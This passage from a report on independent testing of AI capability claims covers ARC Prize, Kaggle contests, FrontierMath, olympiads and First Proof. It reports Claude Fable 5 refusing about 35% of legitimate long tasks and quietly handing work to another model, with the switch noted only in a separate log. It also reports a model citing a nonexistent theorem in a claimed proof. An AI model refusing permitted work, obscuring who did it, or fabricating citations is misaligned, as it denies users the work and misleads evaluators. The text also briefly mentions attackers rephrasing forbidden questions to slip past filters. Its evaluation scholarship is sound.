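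After the second round, the organisers also had OpenAI's o3, a closed model, attempt 50 of that round's problems outside Kaggle. It solved nearly all of them using far more computing power than the contest allowed, whereas the best Kaggle entry had solved about two-thirds. Anyone who had judged AI's mathematical ability by the Kaggle scores that spring would have greatly underestimated it.

### The Konwinski Prize

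The Konwinski Prize, hosted by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, applies the same idea to programming. SWE-bench and its variants test whether a model can resolve issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes) from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many of these issues are old enough for their solutions to be in a model's training data. According to Sculley and colleagues, the prize's organisers avoid this by freezing the submitted models for three months after entries close, collecting new issues during that time, and then running the models on them.

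A model can't have memorised the fix for an issue that didn't exist when entries closed, but its training data may still include the surrounding code or many similar bugs.

The first winner of the Konwinski Prize, announced in July 2025, scored 7.5%. By then, developers were reporting well over 60% for their best models on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination does not necessarily explain the whole difference, because the entrants also used weaker models on limited hardware, and the issues they were given may have been harder. The prize therefore does not test the developers' figures.

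### The ARC Prize on Kaggle

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two tries, and a try succeeds only if every cell is right. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the test to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems rather than memorised knowledge.

| Year | Puzzles | Teams | Entries | Best score |
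|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 55.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466* | 98,208* | 91.25% |

*These two figures include a separate contest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games.

ARC Prize (2024) reported that the 2024 contest raised the best score on the original puzzles from 33% to 55.5%. The foundation then switched to a harder set. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no prior training could solve all of the new puzzles, while the best entry scored 24% at a computing cost of about $0.20 per puzzle.

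The 2026 contest closed on 2 November, and the foundation announced the results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% target. Under the published rules, the Grand Prize is for the best write-up and a separate $150,000 bonus rewards a score of 85%, although press reports connect the 85% target with the Grand Prize.

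Luck can't explain a rise of 67 points, because with 120 puzzles the standard error is only about 4 points for the 2025 winner and under 3 for Chen. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the private puzzles stay on Kaggle's machines. The result is strong evidence that software running offline on modest hardware can now solve most puzzles of this kind.

A high score is weaker evidence of general reasoning. Entrants know the format, have about 1,000 public puzzles to practise on, and can study the previous winners' code. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score. A model of that size can hold very little general knowledge, so its success probably comes largely from training on this type of puzzle.

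Frieder's much larger system scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard. Several agents (copies of the model that can use tools) each wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples. Another component then checked and revised their answers. Frieder concludes that no single technique was decisive, so it is hard to say how much of the score came from the underlying model.

### What a low score says about closed models

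People often take low scores in these contests as evidence that AI in general cannot do a task, and therefore that developers are exaggerating. The ARC contests can be used to check this inference, because ARC Prize also tests closed models on its semi-private puzzles. The Kaggle ranking is based on different puzzles, so small differences between the two sets of scores mean little.

In 2024, ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard for systems that could use leading closed models and about 1,000 times as much computing power as Kaggle entries. ARC Prize reported that progress on this leaderboard closely tracked progress on Kaggle, so the Kaggle results would have looked like a reasonable guide to what closed models could do. Within weeks of that report, however, OpenAI's o3 was far ahead of every Kaggle entry.

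By December 2025, the best verified commercial model had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026*, compared with 24% for the Kaggle winner. A year later the gap had narrowed to less than five percentage points. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, against 91.25% for Chen's entry. The same list shows closed models at 89.2% in early June 2026 and 92.5% in early July, so Chen's entry was roughly four or five months behind them.

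That delay varies, so it can't be used to convert a Kaggle score into an estimate for closed models. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were about four months behind on general benchmarks in May 2026. In First Proof's test that October, the best system built on a closed model solved nine of ten problems, while a system built on the open-weight Kimi K3 solved none. The Kimi K3 system cost about $2,000 to run on the ten problems, so the hardware limits of a Kaggle contest can't explain its failure.

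An open-weight entry can even outscore a closed model if the closed model runs in a generic harness. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Tufa Labs won the 2026 Kaggle contest with 72.56%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard harness but 100% with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. An entrant's harness is usually built for that one task, so a good Kaggle score doesn't show that the entrant's open-weight model is as capable as a closed one.

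A poor Kaggle result therefore does not test claims about closed models. It is better evidence about open-weight models, because thousands of teams with money at stake have tried to get the best out of them, probably with more combined effort than most developers put into a single test. Even then, if Frieder's compressed version of Qwen had failed, the full version might still have succeeded on better hardware.

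After a contest ends, organisers could give the sealed questions to closed models and publish the scores alongside the entrants', as AIMO did with o3. Under Sculley and colleagues' rule, they could never use those questions again, but they would learn how much the restrictions on entrants had lowered their scores.

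## Hidden tests of commercial models

Kaggle's offline contests leave out closed models, which are the subject of many of the boldest capability claims. ARC Prize tests those models separately by sending hidden puzzles to the developer's servers under an agreement that the developer will not keep them. Puzzles sent this way have already leaked by Sculley and colleagues' strict standard. ARC Prize accepts the risk because otherwise the only scores for these models on its puzzles would be the developers' own.

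### How ARC Prize Verified works

ARC Prize began scoring commercial models in 2024 and turned the practice into a formal programme, ARC Prize Verified, in November 2025. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. ARC Prize chooses the models. A commercial service normally needs revenue of more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that many paying customers has to build a generally useful model, not one tuned to a single test.
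2. The developer agrees to zero data retention, meaning that it will not store the puzzles or the model's answers.
3. ARC Prize runs the model once on the semi-private set, which has 100 puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, 120 for ARC-AGI-2 and 55 games for ARC-AGI-3. The model gets no web search, because a search could put a puzzle on the web, and by default it gets no other tools.
4. The run may cost at most $10,000.
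5. ARC Prize publishes the score within 30 days of finishing the test, or within 30 days of the model's release if it tested the model early.

Anyone can buy access to a released model, so the retention agreement is the main step that needs the developer's cooperation, and a developer can block testing by refusing it. The publication rule sets no deadline for a model that the developer never releases, so a developer could in principle have two candidates tested, release the better one and leave the other score unpublished. ARC Prize discourages this by telling developers not to treat its test as a development tool.

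ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning levels (settings for how long the model thinks before it answers) and does not average over repeated runs. The headline figure is then the best of several runs, which biases it slightly upwards.

Some of ARC Prize's money comes from companies whose models are on its leaderboard. ARC Prize names xAI and Google among its supporters, along with Ndea, which was also founded by ARC Prize's co-founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop. AI Engineer, a conference organiser's website, listed contributions reported by August 2026 as $2 million from Ndea and $1 million from xAI. Under ARC Prize's policy, it discloses its donors, sponsors cannot see the hidden puzzles or delay a result, and staff with a stake in a developer take no part in decisions about testing that developer's models.

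A panel of three academics reviews the testing method. When the programme began, ARC Prize said the panel would audit the testing, but the current policy describes a high-level review that does not cover individual results. Outsiders can rerun the public puzzles and compare their results with the outputs ARC Prize publishes, but they have to trust ARC Prize for results on the hidden puzzles.

### Public scores and hidden scores

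ARC Prize scores many systems on both public and hidden puzzles, and a large gap between the two scores suggests that a system has been fitted to the public puzzles. The widest early gap was for a 2020 program that won the first Kaggle contest on these puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives its scores as 39% on the public set and 17% on the hidden one. With 400 public puzzles and 100 hidden ones, that gap is about five standard errors, too large to be luck. The program was not a language model, so it could not have memorised the puzzles from web pages. Its author may have chosen operations that happened to suit the public puzzles, and those puzzles may also have been easier.

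The language models' scores fell by less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 21% on the public puzzles to 14% on the hidden ones, and GPT-4o went from 9% to 5%. Either drop could be due to chance on a set of 100 puzzles. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt's system, which had GPT-4o write and revise many small programs for each puzzle, scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the hidden ones. Its score should have fallen too if the other drops occurred only because the public puzzles were easier, but ARC Prize could not determine the cause.

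ARC Prize now accepts a new score from an outside team's open-source system only if the system's public and hidden results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 limit looks very tight. If the two sets were random samples of 120 puzzles each and a system could solve half of all such puzzles, the gap would have a standard error of 6.5 points and would exceed 3 points about two times in three, even without cheating. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the two sets, which reduces the noise, but probably not by enough to make a gap of more than 3 points a reliable sign of cheating.

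Commercial models do not face these limits. For them, ARC Prize tracks the gap over time, reasoning that a shrinking gap may mean the hidden puzzles have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when models get nearly everything right. In the results ARC Prize had published by late November 2026, ten models each scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

Hiding the puzzles also doesn't stop a developer from training on thousands of similar ones. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or by design. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use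 those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not how much that knowledge raised its score.

### The o3 preview

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a launch event to announce the results of a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o had scored 5% that year. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% on the 100 hidden puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024.

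The second setting used about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize has since revised its cost estimates and now puts the cheaper run at $2,680 and the other at $456,000, or $4,560 per puzzle. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Only the cheaper run was within the $10,000 limit and qualified for the leaderboard.

The preview scored 82.8% and 91.5% on the public puzzles, 7 and 4 points higher than on the hidden ones. Neither gap is large enough to suggest that it had merely memorised the public answers. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which the organisers had released for that purpose. ARC Prize disclosed this at the time and added that it had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much the training had helped.

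OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. When ARC Prize tested it on the same hidden set, it scored 41% at the low reasoning level and 53% at medium, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports. At the high level the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before timing out or failing. It got 82% of those right, but they tended to be the easier ones, so ARC Prize kept the result off the leaderboard. (OpenAI supplied credits for some of this testing, which evidently did not buy it a flattering result.)

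OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could process images, was tuned for chat, and had not been trained directly on the ARC puzzles. Customers also could not use the amount of computing power used in December. Because all of this changed at once, the fall from 75.7% to 53% cannot be attributed to any one cause.

ARC Prize, an outside organisation, confirmed OpenAI's December claim that o3 scores 88%, but only for the preview version. It ran the test on hidden puzzles and disclosed the computing power and training involved. The result did not describe the o3 that customers could buy four months later, for which the best score ARC Prize could reliably measure was 53%.

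### The harness dispute

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. To score a level, the number of moves a good human player needs is divided by the number the system needs, and the result is squared, so a model that takes ten times as many moves as the human gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A total of 8% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 8% of the games.

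At the launch in spring 2026, the foundation announced that official scores would use no harness. In practice it used a minimal one, in which every model got the same short prompt and only its visible reply carried over to the next move. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a clever harness contains its designer's intelligence, so a high score might reflect the designer more than the model.

To support this, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one new game but left it at 0% in another. The foundation concluded that gains from engineered harnesses don't carry over reliably. The 97.1% score also shows that a model can score 0% in the minimal set-up and still be able to play the game. This became the subject of the dispute that July.

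| Announced in 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Hidden | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

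GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, far above the 0.43% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 29 July, OpenAI responded with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which it blamed two features of the official harness for its model's low score.

OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply. The harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, the record could hold about 40 screens, and some games run to several hundred moves.

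OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it used "compaction", in which the model summarises old material before dropping it. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%.

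The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two figures come from different games. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hidden games was only about 60% of its score on the public ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, its hidden score would very roughly have been around 22%, well behind Opus 5. ARC Prize has been inconsistent about which set is harder, since its paper describes the public games as easier and its testing policy describes them as harder. Its results still list GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, so OpenAI's higher figure remains untested on hidden games.

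ARC Prize first replied that it left provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. Chollet then conceded much of OpenAI's point. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He said that different settings for different developers might create a "parity issue", but that this was acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

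ARC Prize has since used two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, also lets a model keep its private reasoning and use its developer's method of compaction. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, scores under the two harnesses differed by 37 points.

The reasoning level also affected GPT-6 Astra's scores much more in the standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than with the adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. In the standard harness, the model unexpectedly scored twice as high with reasoning switched off (35.2%) as at the low level (17.5%). This may be because a model with no private reasoning reasons in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the result supports OpenAI's diagnosis.

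ARC Prize argues that the standard figure is the better measure of the model because a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and because only a shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison. The shared interface also makes the test easier to inspect, since anyone can read the model's notes, while the adapter preserves reasoning that only the developer can see.

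OpenAI argues that it trained the model to work with its earlier reasoning intact, so removing that reasoning tests a product nobody uses. The human comparison supports this argument, because the people who set the baseline remembered their reasoning from one move to the next.

The adapter figure seems the better estimate of what GPT-6 Astra can do, because neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. The original worry about clever harnesses doesn't apply either, since OpenAI did not design the settings for ARC. Comparisons between developers are harder. The standard harness treats every model identically, but it handicaps models trained to rely on private reasoning more than others. The adapter removes that handicap but lets each developer's software affect the result. A ranking based on adapter scores therefore compares systems, and ARC Prize can't isolate the models inside them.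 The foundation foresaw some of this in its launch paper, predicting that the best harness ideas would end up behind developers' own interfaces, where outsiders cannot separate them from the model.

ARC Prize's summary of results gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, so readers also have to check which setup produced it. For GPT-6.2, the summary gives the 100% scored with the adapter, not the 70.3% that Faisal reports for the standard harness.

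ARC Prize has been less consistent about its other rules as the games have become more expensive to run. All twelve GPT-6 Astra runs exceeded the $10,000 limit, costing from about $17,000 to almost $50,000. Claude Opus 4.8 had also exceeded it earlier in the year. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize promised a hard limit per game. It also announced that it had changed the standard prompt to invite models to leave themselves notes, and that it would not retest the six models it had already scored because this would cost about $40,000. Early leaderboard scores are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones. This hardly affects the overall picture, since the early scores were mostly below 1%, but it would matter a lot in a close contest.

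Extra practice may explain some of the rise in scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 statistically tied with two earlier models. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on games like those in the public format, or Witness may measure something else. Hidden games can't show which explanation is right, because they only rule out memorised answers.

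### Claude Fable 5 and data retention

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it introduced a requirement that all prompts and responses be kept for 30 days, including those of business customers who had previously had zero data retention. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and a filter that checks each request in isolation could miss the pattern.

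ARC Prize requires every provider not to retain any test data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

The practical risk was probably small. Anthropic said that its staff could not read stored conversations by default, that a few approved reviewers could see conversations flagged by automated systems, and that a permanent log recorded each access. Those systems were unlikely to mistake coloured grids for an attempt to build a weapon. Zero retention is also only a promise, but an organiser who waives it for one developer will find it hard to insist on it with the next. ARC Prize's refusal was reasonable, but it left Anthropic's leading public model without an independent ARC score when people were deciding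 whether to believe the claims about it.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It classed science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The notice of the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the response, so a tester who overlooked the log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators therefore reported one set of results for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and another that included those Opus 4.8 took over.

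Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule in early September, after pressure from its business customers. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it announced a system in which customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 companies, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, adds that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the model because of the rule.

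ARC Prize has since published scores for Fable 5 of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but none for ARC-AGI-3. Neither ARC Prize's testing policy nor Anthropic's announcement explains which terms applied to the test. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the zero-retention option to customers' "own internal business applications", which doesn't obviously include an outside benchmark, so ARC Prize and Anthropic may have made a separate arrangement. Anthropic's announcement credits the change to its customers and does not mention evaluators, and a non-profit evaluator has much less bargaining power than a customer such as a bank.

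### FrontierMath

OpenAI owned the hidden questions in FrontierMath, having commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems from Epoch AI. It could see most of the solutions, but had a verbal agreement with Epoch AI not to train on them.

OpenAI announced its FrontierMath result for the o3 preview on the same day as the ARC result. It had run the test itself and reported a score of just over 25%, when no other model had passed 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's.

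Epoch AI's 10% does not refute OpenAI's 25%, because Epoch AI tested a different model. The released o3 had also done much worse than the preview on ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize tested both, so a lower FrontierMath score was to be expected even if OpenAI's December figure was entirely honest. No independent group ran the preview on FrontierMath, so the 25% remains untested, whereas the ARC score from the same day is confirmed. For the o3 that customers could use, the claim is narrowed to about 10%.

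After OpenAI's funding became public, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have insisted on telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems about it. It then disclosed the terms of OpenAI's access and set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $70,000 for FrontierMath from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, in March 2025. Disclosing the terms is the more useful change, because a list of donations may not reveal a commission like OpenAI's.

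Epoch AI can compare a model's score on the 50 reserved problems with its score on the rest to check whether access to the solutions helps. The check is fairly weak. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so only a large advantage would be detectable. OpenAI could also see the reserved questions and could have paid its own mathematicians to solve them.

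## Newly written examinations graded by people

Epoch AI reuses FrontierMath's problems with each new model, so OpenAI's early access to them casts doubt on its later scores too. Newly written examinations avoid this problem because the organisers use each one only once, on a publicly known date. If a developer finished training a model before that date, the questions cannot have been in its training data.

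A new question can still have a published source, though. The mathematicians behind First Proof, the test on unpublished research problems, ran into this in their first round in February 2026. As Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports, someone had already written a nearly identical proof for one of their ten problems, and a web archive held a sketch of the proof for another. (The models failed to fill the gaps in the sketch, so that leak did little harm.)

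### Who can mark a proof

If a contest asks only for a number, a program can mark the answers, but a lucky guess earns the same credit as a sound argument. Requiring proofs removes the luck but makes marking much harder, because one false step can invalidate a proof and language models write false steps very fluently.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the project's second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof about the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed heat equation. The proof cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error. On another problem, the same model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed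 it to a paper that contains no such theorem.

The alternative to an expert is a proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) separates five questions that a journal editor implicitly asks a referee, including whether the proof is correct and whether the exposition is adequate. A proof checker can determine whether the proof is correct and can settle part of one other question. It checks the correctness of a long proof better than a referee can, because it either accepts or rejects the proof and can list every axiom the proof depends on.

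However, someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and a mistake in the translation can lead the computer to accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore record whether the formal statement is faithful to the original problem separately from whether the proof passed.

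Having another model grade the answers is cheaper than having people do it. Jiang and colleagues' own system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems from First Proof's second round when graded this way, one of them for a partial result. Expert referees had passed no system on more than six. Ansatz may be better than those systems, since the study allowed continued searches, but First Proof had also published the human solutions before the paper appeared. Jiang and colleagues distinguish their results from expert validation.

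### The 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Official coordinators mark the proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Each system solved five problems completely and failed the sixth.

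The two companies' systems received the same score from different graders. OpenAI ran an unreleased model under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. It then had three former olympiad medallists mark the proofs independently and agree on the scores. Google DeepMind arranged for the IMO's coordinators to mark the solutions from its system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, by the criteria they used for students. The IMO's president confirmed the result.

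The gold-medal threshold that year was exactly 35, so one lost point would have meant silver. A Google DeepMind researcher objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which the IMO does not publish. The objection to the word "gold" is fair but has little bearing on what the model could do, since scoring 34 on new olympiad problems is about as impressive as scoring 35. OpenAI also published the model's proofs, so any mathematician could check them.

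The IMO said it could not validate the methods, the amount of computing power or the absence of human help. Official marking therefore confirmed Google DeepMind's score, but the conditions under which it was achieved rest on the company's word. OpenAI's conditions also rest on its own word, and the organisers did not test its score.

There was also a dispute about when companies should announce their results. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony. An IMO coordinator wrote that the organisers had asked the companies working with them to wait a week to avoid overshadowing the students, and that OpenAI was not one of those companies. OpenAI's researchers replied that an organiser had asked them only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that they had done so. Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday 21 July, with the IMO's permission. Most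 of the argument was about courtesy, but a delay also gives independent markers time to finish before the press reports the results.

Neither company's customers could use the systems that scored 35. MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich that runs models on new mathematics contests, tested the models available to the public that month and had experienced judges mark the proofs. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 out of 42, well short of the 19 needed for bronze, even though MathArena had generated 32 attempts at each problem and submitted the most promising. The unreleased systems may have had better models, more computing power or a better way of choosing among attempts. Neither company had claimed that its result applied to the chatbots then on sale, but anyone who read the headlines that way greatly overestimated those chatbots.

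### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, after the olympiad in Shanghai, several systems had 42 out of 42. The evidence behind these scores varies a lot.

| System | Who ran it | Who graded it | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 | RedNote | IMO organisers, according to RedNote | Problems released after the students' exam; fixed deadline; no human intervention |
| Celia | Huawei | No grader named | Problems released after the students' exam; fixed deadline |
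| Axiom Math's system | Deedy Das, an investor | No grader named | None reported |
| Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kimi K3 | Deedy Das | No grader named | None reported |

RedNote, a Chinese social media company, has the best-supported claim. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the company said it had submitted its answers to the IMO's organisers for grading and that the rules strictly forbade human intervention. A news agency report, Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026), describes the problem release and deadline as applying to the technology firms in general. Huawei therefore probably took part in the same process, but the report doesn't name anyone who marked Huawei's answers.

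The last two rows come from a LinkedIn post by Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Das said he had given the questions to four systems and that all of them had scored full marks. A bigger problem than Menlo's investment is that olympiad solutions tend to appear on public forums within hours, so a model with web access could have looked them up. Axiom's best-known system, AxiomProver, writes proofs in Lean. If it did so here, the computer check would replace a human grader, provided the problems were translated into Lean correctly.

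I don't doubt the general picture that several systems could solve all six problems by July 2026. Only seven of the 666 students did. But if that many systems get a perfect score, the olympiad can no longer show which of them is best, and the next improvement won't show up in the results.

### The 2025 programming finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives each university team of three students five hours and one computer to solve twelve problems. Software marks each submitted program by running it on hidden test cases, which avoids disputes about lenient graders.

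At the world finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and Google's solved ten, while the best student team solved eleven. Both companies kept to the five-hour limit under arrangements made with the organisers, and the contest's own judging system marked their programs. OpenAI used GPT-5, which was already on sale, and an unreleased model. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and the unreleased model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

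These results confirm that the systems could solve the problems in the time allowed. They are weak evidence that AI is better at programming than the best students, because the companies could run many attempts in parallel on hardware they chose, while the students had to take turns at a keyboard.

### First Proof's trial round

First Proof tries to fix most of these weaknesses and uses problems from research instead of contests. Mathematicians contribute results they have proved in their own work but not yet published.

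Its first round was deliberately informal. Eleven mathematicians posted ten problems on 5 February 2026 and released their solutions about a week later. Anyone could try the problems with any system, and nobody formally graded the results. When the organisers tried public models themselves, the models produced confident proofs of all ten problems. Two of these proofs were correct, including the one for the problem that already had a written proof.

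OpenAI posted ten attempts by an unreleased model, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Howlett reports that mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its solution to the second problem and said that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct, with others still under review.

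OpenAI also explained how it had produced the proofs. The model was still in training, so it changed during the week. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts commented on them, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that the project's rules forbade such input. OpenAI admitted that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

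The claim about six problems therefore covers only about five, and the claim that a model solved them with "limited human supervision" is impossible to assess. Suggesting a strategy can help very little or provide most of the solution, depending on the problem.

### The June benchmark

For the second round, First Proof took over the running of the systems. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the procedure:

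1. Mathematicians submitted problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss them with any AI system except under zero data retention, and not to work for AI companies from March to September.
2. Each author recorded in advance how novel and how difficult the problem was. An expert checked the human solution.
3. The authors tried the problems on several leading public models with a 30-minute limit. None of the ten problems finally chosen fell to these models.
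4. First Proof ran each entrant on its own rented machines. A system got all ten problems at once, had 24 hours, and received no further input.
5. Thirty expert referees marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution had two or three referees, and the editors then settled on one verdict.

The referees used the categories of a mathematics journal. "Essentially flawless" meant only stylistic objections remained. "Minor revisions" covered errors a specialist could fix so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. "Major revisions" meant the strategy might work but needed substantial repair, and the referees rejected anything worse. The first two categories counted as passes.

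| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service kept it from producing a solution to the sixth problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, solved that problem on its own, so ProofCouncil would probably have had seven passes. Momus also had technical faults, so its score is a weak guide to what it can do.

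With ten problems and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is about one and a half problems, so the order of the top three means little. The costs are more informative. UCLA's harness, which was built around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed the same five problems as that model did alone, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil's spending did bring some benefit, including a proof about the heat equation that differed from the human one and that all three referees rated essentially flawless. But it also spent $951 on a problem on which no system made substantial progress.

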